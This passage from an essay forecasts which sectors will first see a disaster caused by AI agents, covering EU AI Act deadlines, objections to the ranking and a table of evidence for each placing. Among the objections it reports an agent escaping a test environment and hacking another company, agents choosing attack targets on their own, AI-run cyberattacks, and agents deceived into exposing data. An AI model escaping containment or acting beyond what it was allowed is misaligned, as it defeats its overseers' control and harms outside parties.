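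Both can be right despite the mismatch, because the EU's legislators wanted to protect rights as well as safety. Their list therefore includes hiring, schools and border control, where an unjust decision can ruin a life without causing a disaster. The list also classifies systems by their intended purpose, which is a poor guide to an agent that acts outside its task. The election entry, for instance, covers systems meant to influence how people vote, but not a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date by mistake.

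The rules will also arrive late for a forecast that ends in 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the date for the Annex III rules and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so these rules will do little to prevent a disaster in 2027. Legislators postponed both dates this year, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly gave Brussels more time.

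### The case against the ranking

The strongest reason to doubt that software will have the first disaster is that agents have already taken more actions there than in any other sector, and the known failures ended with most of the data recovered and the service running. Engineers keep backups, release changes gradually and practise recovering from mistakes. A sector with far fewer agents could have the first disaster if each action there were riskier, and nobody knows how risky the actions are in each sector. The ranking rests on the assumption that agents' growing access to shared services will outweigh engineers' skill at repair, and it could easily be wrong.

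The scores may also give too little weight to regulation. Banks and hospitals may wait until other industries have made the early mistakes, and then give agents only narrow tasks with good checks. In that case, the scores for finance and health care are too high, and the score for customer service, which needs no licence, is too low.

However, staff sometimes use AI even where official policy is cautious. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British family doctors by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, a fifth said they used tools such as ChatGPT in their clinical work, at a time when there was little formal guidance on it. A benefits officer could similarly paste case files into a personal agent and copy out the decisions. An agency that reports no use of agents might therefore have plenty, with no logs of it and none of the limits that an official project would set. This would move public benefits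 and health care up the list of sectors likely to see disasters first.

Attackers are a more serious difficulty because they choose their targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The ranking leaves out attacks in which criminals run their own agent, since no organisation delegated that task, but such an attack could easily cause a disaster before any delegated task does. An agent may even choose a target by itself. Reuters mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

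Attacks also reveal coupling that ordinary mistakes do not. Health care scored 1 for coupling because doctors treat patients separately, but in 2024 criminals shut down Change Healthcare, which processed payments and insurance claims for much of American medicine. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not bill insurers, and the attack cost Change Healthcare's parent company about $3 billion. If health care scored 3 for coupling, its sum would rise to 12 and its product to 54, the same as software and IT operations.

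### What would count for or against it by the end of 2028

| Placing | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT, first | An agent's faulty change or password reset causes the first disaster | Agents routinely install changes at the largest cloud companies, and none causes a loss above $50 million |
| Finance, second | An agent freezes or misdirects payments for at least 50,000 people, after a larger failure in IT | Major banks let agents release payments alone, and no resulting loss exceeds $20 million |
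| Health care, third | Investigators link several deaths at different clinics to one agent | Independent audits of a million unsupervised renewals find no deaths |
| Public benefits, fourth | An agency has to reverse 50,000 decisions that an agent made, at a cost below $200 million | A wrongful-debt scheme run by agents passes $200 million, or agencies still use agents only for drafting |
| Customer service, fifth | A deceived agent exposes data or gives refunds worth over $50 million | Losses stay below $5 million, or one reaches $200 million |
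| Energy and transport, sixth | Agents in control rooms still only advise | A grid operator lets agents switch equipment alone, and 50,000 customers lose power through an error |
| Law, last | Courts keep punishing false citations, but no agent's error costs clients $20 million | One defective clause or filing costs clients $200 million |

If no disaster has happened by then, the fairest test is to compare the largest loss that an agent materially contributed to in each sector. Software and IT should have the largest or close to it, and law the smallest. If customer service or public benefits has the largest instead, the factors probably give too much weight to coupling and too little to the number of people an agent deals with. The forecast about the worst disaster will be much harder to test, because a grid failure on the scale of Texas is unlikely within two years even if the forecast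 is right about energy and transport.
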